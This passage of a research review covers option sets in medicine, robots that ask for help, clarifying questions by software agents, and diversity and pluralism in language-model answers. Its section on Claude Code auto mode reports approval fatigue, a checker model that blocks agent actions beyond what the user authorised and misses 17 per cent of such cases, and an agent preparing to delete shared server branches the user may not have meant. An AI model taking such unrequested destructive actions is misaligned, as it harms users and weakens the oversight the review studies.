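| First: best single-treatment policy | 96% | 35% | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| First: lower-bound rule, linear model | 97% | 92% | 1.62 | 2.27 |
| First: lower-bound rule, random forest | 100% | 100% | 2.64 | 1.51 |
| First: conformal sets | 98% | 93% | 1.63 | 2.28 |
| Second: best single-treatment policy | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 2.52 |
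| Second: lower-bound rule, linear model | 97% | 82% | 2.08 | 1.91 |
| Second: lower-bound rule, random forest | 100% | 100% | 2.15 | 1.99 |
| Second: conformal sets | 100% | 97% | 1.51 | 2.49 |

The 35 per cent in the first row is close to the maximum, because a single recommendation can't include two equally good treatments. The single-treatment policy therefore made few mistakes. In the first test, the lower-bound rule with a linear model offered nearly all the good alternatives with almost no downside, and its average of 1.62 treatments was close to the ideal of 1.64. The random forest, a more flexible model that gave wider ranges, never missed a best treatment but added so many poor ones that a random pick from its sets did about a third worse.

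The linear model suited the first test because a straight line separated the two groups of patients, but in the second test a random pick from its sets did 24 per cent worse than the single-treatment policy. The conformal sets did well in both tests, but they relied on one of the best learning algorithms for their guesses, and nobody can look up which model fits real patients.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied conformal sets to records of 18,538 fertility treatment cycles, in which doctors chose among six doses of a hormone that stimulates the ovaries. The score was the yield of follicles, which contain the eggs. The most cautious sets included most doses. As the sets became stricter, high doses dropped out and medium ones remained, consistent with recent clinical evidence for lower doses.

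The score leaves out the known risk of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, which too strong a response can cause. A doctor can allow for this risk by choosing the lowest dose in the set. According to the estimates, that choice improved control of estradiol levels, which are linked to the syndrome, and reduced the yield only marginally. A doctor can use a set to correct for a misspecified objective in this way if the safer option scores nearly as well as the best one and the doctor knows which option is safer.

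The second real case used 32,480 records of accident victims to decide who should receive a massive blood transfusion. With only two options, a set contains either one option or both, and when it contains both, the doctor chooses. The preferred method gave both options for 15 per cent of 6,679 new patients. All the methods had estimated values close to that of the doctors' decisions, so the records provide no evidence that patients would do better with the system.

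### What past records can't show

None of the doctors in these datasets chose from one of the sets. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reviews earlier medical studies and classes Tang's, like several others, as "retrospective evaluation only". Tang and colleagues evaluated the sets without a doctor's judgement, by dividing 99 per cent of the probability among the treatments in the set.

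Missing information is a deeper problem. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that a treatment system works from an imperfect record of the patient's condition. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues have to assume that, among patients with the same record, the doctor's choice of treatment was unrelated to how the patients would have responded. Yet one reason to offer doctors a set is that they use information the records leave out.

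Suppose that 200 patients have identical records, but half of them look worse at the bedside. A strong drug raises survival in that half from 60 to 70 per cent. In the other half, 90 per cent survive with or without it. Doctors give the strong drug to the patients who look worse and a mild one to the rest. The records then show 70 per cent survival with the strong drug and 90 per cent with the mild one, with ranges of roughly 62–78 and 85–95. The greatest-lower-bound rule would drop the strong drug, even though it is the only one that helps anyone. More records of the same kind would narrow the ranges and make this wrong result look more certain.

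Knowledge about patients' preferences doesn't distort the estimates in this way if it is unrelated to the result being measured. For example, if patients choose between two drugs only because they dislike needles, the records still allow a fair comparison. Doctors can therefore use sets built from records more safely to respect patients' wishes than to make diagnoses.

### What physicians did with a list

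*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how doctors respond to a set of treatments. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six written cases, based on real patients and selected for difficulty. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments. Five experts had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI system's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating.

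Each physician received one of three kinds of advice and also decided one case without advice. The system estimated the risk of each treatment from the outcomes of similar patients. The last column shows the estimated result if physicians had always followed the advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
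| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation did significantly better than the list of options to avoid. Its lead over the list of options to consider could be due to chance, as could every difference between the aided and unaided physicians. The results therefore don't show that a set is worse than a single answer, but they also don't support the idea that a set protects doctors from a poor model.

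Physicians given a single recommendation often improved on it. When it was poor, they tended to choose a similar treatment, for example keeping the recommended amount of fluid but changing the vasopressors. Those given a list of options chose one of them in 38.5 per cent of decisions, compared with 15.6 per cent without advice, and the increase was no smaller when the options were poor. A few complained that the suggestions conflicted. Sivaraman and colleagues think a list takes more effort to understand and leaves less attention for the patient.

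The last column also tests the historical-practice assumption, because Sivaraman and colleagues calculated it in much the same way, by sampling from unaided physicians' choices that agreed with the advice. When physicians were shown options to consider, this method predicted that 31.2 per cent of their choices would be optimal. In fact 47.9 per cent were, because the physicians were free to choose outside the set and usually did. If they had been required to choose from the set, the prediction might have been about right, and the system would have made their decisions much worse.

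These lists contained the treatments with the lowest estimated risk. The treatments didn't have to pass a test such as Tang's rule or the greatest-lower-bound rule, which might have produced better sets. The difficult cases also put the system at a disadvantage. In the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions overall, but not for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, for whom a doctor would most want to see more than one option.

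## Robots and software agents that ask when several actions remain

A robot or software agent can act without showing anyone its set of possible actions. If only one action passes the test, the system carries it out without telling anyone. If several pass, it asks a person to choose. By contrast, a doctor who gets a list of treatments for every patient has to read it every time, even when the choice is easy.

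*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a version of this design for robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

### From an instruction to a question

One of their test scenes is an office kitchen with two drawers and a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi on the counter. Someone tells the robot to put the Coke in the drawer, without saying which one. KnowNo then works as follows:

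1. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four different next steps. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
2. The program asks the model which option is right and records the probability the model gives to each letter from A to E.
3. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold, which conformal prediction has set using 400 earlier scenes with known right answers.
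4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person which one they want.

The options below are from the paper, but the probabilities are invented.

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| Put the Coke in the top drawer | 0.46 |
| Put the Coke in the bottom drawer | 0.40 |
| Pick up the Coke | 0.07 |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 |
| Pick up the Pepsi | 0.02 |

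With a threshold of 0.25, the first two options remain, and the robot asks whether the person means the top or the bottom drawer. If the person had said "the top drawer", the first option might have had a probability of 0.93, and the robot would have acted without asking.

The program scores a letter for each option rather than the whole sentence, because a sentence becomes less probable with every word, which penalises long options. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences in scenes with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked every time, compared with 79 per cent of the time with letters.

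Tasks with several steps need a stricter test. If each of ten sets contains the right action 97 per cent of the time, all ten do so only about 74 per cent of the time. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration example and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step. A threshold low enough to keep that action also keeps the right action at every other step.

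### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots. In one task, a robot arm that knew only some of a person's tastes sorted three toy foods by those tastes. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored or threw away things in a kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Planned the right actions | 76% | 87% |
| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
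| Completed by a robot that never asks | 38% | 51% |
| Tasks in which KnowNo asked | 92% | 67% |

The kitchen robot planned correctly more often than it succeeded, because the guarantee covers only the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out. Asking 67 questions per 100 tasks raised its success rate by 25 percentage points. A simpler method, which adds up the model's unadjusted probabilities until they reach a chosen total, had to ask questions in 81 per cent of kitchen tasks to plan equally well.

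These rates depend heavily on how ambiguous the instructions are. In simulated scenes where the only ambiguity was an unusual word, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, the robot asked 18 per cent of the time. When the person said "next to" but had a particular side in mind, it asked 69 per cent of the time.

Some of KnowNo's questions are unnecessary. In one type of kitchen task, the person asks for a cola, and either Coke or Pepsi will do, but KnowNo still asks if both options pass the threshold.

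*CoFineLLM* (2025) warns that the rate of questions can become "prohibitively high" because developers train language models first and apply conformal prediction afterwards. Its method trains the model to produce smaller sets with the same coverage. KnowNo needs the model's probabilities. When those probabilities aren't available, *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, points to a variant called LofreeCP.

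### When the set is wrong

The model's list of actions may not include the right one. Suppose the person wants the Coke in a desk drawer across the room. The right answer is "an option not listed here", and if that option passes the threshold, the person can explain what they want. In the example, its probability is only 0.05, so it is excluded. The robot asks about the top and bottom drawers, and the person has to stop it. The task fails, but the person's involvement prevents any harm.

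Nobody gets a chance to correct the robot when the model is confident in a wrong action. If the model wrongly gave "pick up the Pepsi" a probability of 0.95, the robot would pick up the Pepsi without asking. A target success rate of 85 per cent allows 15 failures in 100 tasks, and all of them could happen this way.

Calibration can correct a model's overconfidence only if it appears in the calibration examples. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E, the method still reached its planning target by asking for help in 86 per cent of cases.

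An instruction can also be clear but harmful. If someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot may ask which they mean. If they say "the metal bowl", only one action fits the instruction, so the robot has no reason to ask and may start a fire. Asking would not help much, because the person would probably confirm the instruction. Preventing this kind of harm requires a separate safety rule, such as a shield.

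The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. If they got one question in ten wrong, the kitchen robot's planning success rate could fall by up to 7 percentage points.

### Software agents and missing details

ClarifyGPT, as *CONTRA* (2026) describes it, checks whether a request for software is ambiguous by having a language model write several programs for it and running them all on the same inputs. If the programs behave differently, it uses the differences to write a question. For example, if someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list, one version may turn [3, 1, 3] into [3, 1] and another may turn it into [1, 3], so ClarifyGPT can ask whether the order matters. Programs that differ only in how they are written don't lead to a question. The method doesn't detect a wrong assumption that every program shares.

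Many agents have a tool for asking the user and decide when to use it, without an explicit set of possible actions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. All three models now have successors, so the exact rates are out of date.

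In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five details in each of 300 tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. The table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database queries, all details given | Database queries, had to ask | Programming, all details given | Programming, had to ask |
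|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The test is deliberately harsh. An agent must resolve every gap to pass, so one with a 60 per cent chance of resolving each of four gaps would pass only 13 per cent of single attempts. Trinh and colleagues also chose gaps that agents can't fill by guessing. The results show that these models often fail to detect missing information, but not how often that causes ordinary tasks to fail.

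*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two details from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete in at least one of three attempts when given every detail. With one detail missing, it succeeded on 60.5 per cent of tasks, or 73.7 per cent if it could ask. With two missing, the rates were 38.7 and 80.6 per cent. Asking helped more when two details were missing, perhaps because larger gaps are easier to notice. In a related test, vague phrases such as "the file" could cause more trouble than leaving the detail out, because they led agents to guess confidently.

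Telling agents to ask seems to help. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks based on real freelance programming jobs that each paid at least 4,000 dollars. They told the agents to clarify the important details before starting, and another AI model played the client. With no chance to ask, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 per cent of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash 5 per cent. Asking raised these rates to 49 and 39 per cent, while giving the models every requirement at the start raised them to 75 and 71 per cent. The agents therefore still missed a lot when they could ask, and for a few requirements they misunderstood the client's answer.

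Developers can also train models to ask for clarification. On one set of instructions, an agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026) did so for 85.6 per cent of the vague ones. Across all the instructions, vague and clear, it decided correctly whether to ask 84 per cent of the time.

### When an answer comes too late

An answer helps less once an agent has acted on a wrong assumption. Gulati and colleagues tested this by supplying the missing detail at fixed points during a task, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts when the missing detail was the goal or the data source.

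| When the detail arrived | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An early answer about the goal was almost as good as a complete instruction, but most of the benefit was gone by 30 per cent of the way through the task. In the separate office sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50 per cent.

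On programming tasks with a missing rule, agents did better with an answer 90 per cent of the way through than with none, so the claim in the paper's abstract that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking is too strong. The tasks in the table took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10 per cent" means the first or second action. These tasks are weak evidence about jobs that take hours.

### Approval fatigue

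Questions only help if people read them. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests, more than the 93 per cent the company had reported earlier. But they rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them. People may read plans more carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

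Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

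Anthropic used these results to justify making the checker the default. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the results are consistent with behaviour outside the experiment, where Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

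None of these studies measured how often people who have to choose, for example between two drawers, simply take the first option.

### Agents that work for hours

Suppose a job has 200 decision points, and 5 per cent of them leave more than one option. The agent then interrupts the person ten times on average. If each answer takes 15 minutes to arrive, the job takes two and a half hours longer.

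Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions in a job and asks a person whenever more than one option remains, which happens at 5 per cent of decisions. If the person has gone to bed, the agent stops at its first question, on average at the 20th decision. Its chance of finishing without a question is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 30,000. To finish half of such jobs overnight, it would have to ask at only about 0.35 per cent of decisions.

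Requiring higher reliability leads to larger sets and more questions. If a job has 200 decisions and errors are independent, each set needs about 99.95 per cent coverage for all 200 to contain the right action in 90 per cent of jobs. Calibrating on whole jobs avoids the assumption of independence but takes a lot of labelling. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 examples of tasks with several steps. If each example had 200 decisions instead of about three, labelling would take around 270 hours.

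Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that people can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for approval. An Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

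An agent can reduce interruptions by asking all its questions at the start, but it may not know what to ask until it has explored its environment. In a test by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database and 11 per cent when it had only the written request. In *SWE-Clar*, the agents could inspect the files they had received while they questioned the client, but had to finish asking before they started building. A person could answer a batch of questions like this and then leave the agent to work, though gaps that appear only during the work would still cause interruptions or guesses.

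### Asking only about costly actions

An agent could also ask only before irreversible actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar approach. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its project. A second model checks most other actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for a safer way, and the system asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

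In one of the company's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. The agent prepared to delete the copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The checker is designed to stop such deletions.

In tests, the checker blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, so a job with 200 harmless actions would be needlessly blocked less than once on average. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved.

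A rule that covers only irreversible actions also misses mistakes that waste a lot of work. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The user could undo any of those edits, but the whole report is wrong.

In principle, an agent should ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the loss from interrupting someone. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, using invented numbers. An interruption takes five minutes, and KnowNo keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25.

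| Decision | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Time lost if wrong | Expected loss | KnowNo | Irreversible actions only | Expected loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top or bottom drawer | 50% | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | Asks | Acts | Acts |
| Fiscal or calendar quarters | 30% | 3 hours | 54 minutes | Asks | Acts | Asks |
| Delete branches on the server | 2% | 16 hours | 19 minutes | Acts | Asks | Asks |

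KnowNo asks about the drawer, which hardly matters, but deletes the branches without asking. The expected loss rule makes the best choice in each row, but it needs reliable probabilities and loss estimates. Pu and colleagues separately measured the benefits and drawbacks of asking, and left combining them to future work.

The estimates can also leave out the most important fact, for example that the backups on a full disk are the only copies. The expected loss rule would then let an agent delete them, while a fixed rule to ask before any permanent deletion would still make it ask first. When asked, the owner would have to notice the danger, which few of Anthropic's testers did.

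## Language models asked for several answers

KnowNo used a language model to write the robot's possible next steps. People do something similar when they ask a chatbot for five company names or several ways to word an email. Such lists are less useful when the model repeats itself.

### One answer many times, or one list

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, but the answers are often nearly the same. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested models on questions with at least 20 right answers, such as naming a US state. In 100 separate attempts, GPT-4.1 gave on average 9 per cent of the right answers. When asked for 20 answers at a time, again 100 in total, it gave 61 per cent.

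Zhang and colleagues explain that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a very familiar joke, but for five jokes it is a varied list. Repeated sampling is still useful because it shows how strongly the model favours an answer. If a model asked to name a US state answers California in 95 of 100 attempts, a list that mentions each state once doesn't show that preference.

### How training narrows the answers

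Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text. They then train it to imitate good answers and, usually, to produce answers that people rate highly. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They write the rating of an answer y as

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y),

leaving out noise, where u(y) is how useful the answer really is, p(y) is how likely the original model was to give it, and α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best result under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

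p(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If two jokes are equally good, only the first factor makes one more likely than the other. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, so that γ is 6. If one joke was twice as likely as the other before training, it is 2⁶, or 64, times as likely afterwards. A small misspecification in the rating, which is a proxy objective, has almost eliminated one of two equally good answers.

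Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Some of that preference may be justified, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity.

Preference training can't be the only cause of the loss of variety. In one family of models, a measure of how much poems differed in meaning fell from 45.4 per cent in the original model to 20.8 per cent after training on example answers, which involved no preference ratings. It then fell to 10.8 per cent after training on preferences.

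*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers a less worrying explanation for open-ended questions. It finds that training removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers and makes the rest longer, so that one answer contains much of the variety that used to be spread across several. This could explain the results for questions that call for information, but not those for jokes or US states, where each reply contains a single item.

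### Ways to widen them

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask a model for several answers and a probability for each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those requested one at a time. The table shows the results for poems, with higher numbers being better.

| Model | Variety: one poem / list / list with probabilities | Quality: one poem / list / list with probabilities |
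|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 / 10.6 / 15.2 | 68.6 / 65.6 / 63.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8 / 17.2 / 17.0 | 60.6 / 61.4 / 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 / 22.2 / 28.2 | 65.6 / 66.4 / 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 / 24.2 / 28.0 | 48.7 / 41.5 / 41.5 |

Poem quality fell clearly for GPT-4.1 and Llama. It rose most for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that model was also judging its own poems. GPT-4.1's quality did not fall when it was asked for further batches in the same conversation, where it scored 69.6.

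On the questions with many right answers, GPT-4.1's share of correct answers fell only from 100 to 97 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method did not reduce safety. A developer who tests safety should count a list as a failure if any of its answers is harmful, because one harmful answer is enough for a user to misuse.

The probabilities seem to add little. For GPT-4.1, asking for a list raised the share of right answers from 9 to 61 per cent, and adding probabilities raised it to 66 per cent. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the method lowered coverage from 92.8 to 87.2 per cent for GPT-4o and raised it from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent for a small Llama model.

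The probabilities are also easy to misread. When Claude Sonnet 4 listed US states, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text, so they describe how common an answer is rather than how good it is. Users can ask for answers with a probability below 10 per cent to get more unusual ones, whereas KnowNo discards options whose probability is too low.

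Other researchers change how models are trained. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to link different kinds of answer to explicit markers, so that a marker can be used to request one kind. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to keep several correct approaches to mathematics and programming problems. This also helps later training, because a model that always tries the same solution gets no feedback on others.

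### Answers that present several views

On a contested question, a single answer can contain a set of views. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) use the term Overton pluralism for answers that present every reasonable view. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that people accept in public debate. They distinguish this from letting users steer a model towards one view, and from making a model's many separate answers match the spread of opinion in a population.

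Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured it with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight models:

1. Each participant wrote their own view on three questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each model's answer represented it.
2. They also voted on statements by other participants, and a program grouped people who voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint.
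3. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4.
4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over the questions.

On gun control, for example, there were six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, support for stricter laws (61 per cent of participants) and a mixed position (5 per cent), would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by its share of participants, the score would be 0.66.

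The average score was 0.39, ranging from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. The answers of all eight models combined covered only 0.69. On the version weighted by supporters, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to score higher, at 0.53.

A model may get a low score even when it includes a view, because people may give a 3 when their opinion appears beside five others, even if the answer states it fairly. Also, typically only six to nine people decided whether an answer covered their viewpoint, since about 60 people rated each question and there were seven to ten groups on average.

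The ranking also depends on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on political questions and DeepSeek V3 last, but on questions about everyday values, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. In a smaller version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 people and 30 questions, o4-mini came first overall.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and repeating the survey for each new one would be expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings so that they could assess later models such as GPT-5.1. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they calculated it by replacing one model's ratings at a time and keeping the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. Comparing all eight predicted scores in their table with the eight human scores gives only about 0.26, mainly because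 Gemini's predictions ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people's ratings ranked it seventh. Small errors can change the order because the scores are close together, but the automatic method is not yet reliable for ranking models.

Other benchmarks define the views differently. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks online discussions into separate claims and counts how many of them a model's answer includes. It finds that models cover fewer views once a user reveals their own beliefs, which is when another view might be most useful. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares a model's outputs with individual people's responses, so it does not have to define categories of opinion beforehand.

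### Who decides what is reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The two tests can conflict. A belief that the evidence refutes passes the second test if 30 per cent of people hold it, while a specialist view with some evidence behind it passes the first even if hardly anyone has heard of it.

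Poole-Dayan and colleagues let participants define the viewpoints, which has the advantage that neither the developer nor an AI model chooses which opinions exist. But nobody checks whether those opinions are well founded. The participants were also all in the United States, and the acceptable range for a question about free speech could be very different elsewhere. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that their scores depend on context.

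*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring validity alongside coverage. Let H be the set of views that people support and M the set that the model presents. Then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

An answer that presents 12 positions on gun control, including all six that participants held, has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5. According to the survey, H also depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible, and how the judges' disagreements were settled. The survey suggests using a separate H for each group. This makes the disagreement visible, but a developer still has to decide which groups get their own H.

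### Recommendations that training rules out

When a company buys access to a model, the model's vendor has already made many of these decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) studies which recommendations a model can still reach after its vendor has trained it. Park used 20 scenarios. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the levels or halt production to find the cause. Park asked each model 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' demands, a financial crisis and competition.

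Park counted how often a pressure changed the majority recommendation. The count included only scenarios where the model at first favoured the option, such as halting production, that was closer to vendors' stated values.

| Model | Scenarios counted | Recommendation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before instruction and alignment training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| The same model after it | 19 of 20 | 8.8% |
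| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.7% |

Only the two Llama rows isolate the effect of training, because the vendors of the other models don't release untrained versions. Even the contrast between those rows exaggerates how flexible the original model was. In the ten scenarios counted, it favoured the first option only 58 per cent of the time on average, so a small change or chance variation in the sampling was enough to reverse its preference. The model may have been close to indifferent rather than responsive to the company's situation.

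People may also want this rigidity. A food company's customers would probably be glad that the model still takes contamination into account in a financial crisis. Park accepts that the limits that prevent harmful recommendations also block some legitimate ones. In a separate test, training changed which of five groups the model tended to rank first. The original Llama model ranked shareholders first in 69 per cent of attempts and customers first in 8 per cent. After training, the figures were 28 per cent for shareholders and 42 per cent for customers.

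Park made the models choose between two given options and didn't ask for lists. A model that always recommends halting production might still mention monitoring if asked for alternatives. But a user who asks it five times for one recommendation will probably get the same advice each time.

### Models that choose from a menu

A developer may also have a language model pick from the set, which requires the model to recognise which options pass the test. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* with matching problems, such as assigning doctors to hospitals. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their current matches. A stricter rule forbids any doctor and hospital who are not matched to each other but would each find the other at least as good as their current match. If every doctor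 and hospital is indifferent between all the options, every pair not matched to each other breaks the stricter rule, so no matching passes.

Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to either produce a valid matching or select one from a menu of four or five. The models often selected an invalid matching even when the menu included a valid one, although selecting should be easier because it only requires checking each option. Nearly all the invalid matchings they selected satisfied only a weaker version of the validity rule.

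The models also made opposite mistakes in the two tasks about whether a solution existed. If they were allowed to answer that there was no matching, they did so too often when asked to produce one. They chose "none of the above" too rarely when selecting from a list. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that reports no solution when asked to produce one will also reject a list of bad options.

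Hosseini and colleagues used other AI models to infer from a model's written reasoning which rule it was trying to apply. The matching it selected often broke that rule. Inferring intentions this way is uncertain, but the finding suggests that a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the choice is valid.

The models also supplied rankings they hadn't been given. Suppose someone has ranked 21 items, and a model is asked whether that person would prefer their favourite alone or the other 20 together. The ranking doesn't settle this, but all four models nearly always chose the option with the favourite, usually without saying that they had made an assumption. They might also rank one option above another when the two are on a par.

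*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) studies another failure, in which an AI system misunderstands which options it can choose from. In the paper's example, someone asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the system recommends one from a political science journal because it interprets "economics" too broadly.

Their model separates the system's preferences from its perception of the options. Suppose it ranks hotel A above B and B above C, but mistakes A for B, B for C, and C for A. If someone asks it to choose between B and C, it compares C and A instead and recommends A, which wasn't on the list. Its preferences are consistent, so a test that checks only for consistent preferences would miss the problem.

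Offering the hotel system only B would reveal its misreading, because it would recommend C. Kops and Tsakas prove that such single-option menus reveal every misreading, provided that the system understands one menu as part of another exactly when it is. To rule out recommendations from outside the menu, they also require that interpreting a menu a second time changes nothing. The hotel system fails this requirement because it turns A into B and then B into C.

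Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how often real systems do this. A program can check that the recommendation is on the menu if the menu is a written list, but not if the user only describes it, as with "the economics literature".

### How many options to show

A longer list is more likely to include something the user wants, but it takes longer to read and, as the calculation for reviewers of plans showed, can make a harmful choice more likely. Users can also improve a short list by describing what they want more precisely. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models this trade-off for a shopping assistant. Each product and each user's taste is a point on a d-dimensional sphere, and users value a product more the closer it is to their taste. The user spends effort on putting information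 into the request and on searching the list, then takes the best product on it.

If the assistant draws its suggestions at random from what it believes the user might want, it is often best to combine a fairly precise request with a list of several suggestions. The ideal length of the list grows as exp(αd), where d is the number of dimensions and α depends on the effort that the request and the list each require. Dong and colleagues give an example with 15 dimensions, an α of 0.15 and a list of 15 products, although their formula gives between nine and ten. If the assistant can instead move its suggestions closer to the user's stated request and there are many dimensions, it is best to rely entirely on either the request or the list, whichever takes less effort.

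A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how the trade-off works. Suppose each suggestion has a 30 per cent chance of suiting the user, a suitable one saves an hour, and each takes five minutes to read. The expected saving from n suggestions, in minutes, is

60 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) − 5n.

The expected saving is highest with four suggestions, at about 26 minutes. If a more precise request raises each suggestion's chance of working to 60 per cent, three suggestions are best, and the expected saving rises to about 41 minutes. The more precise request is worth writing if it takes less than about 15 extra minutes. But if the suggestions are all versions of one idea, they succeed or fail together, and one suggestion is best.

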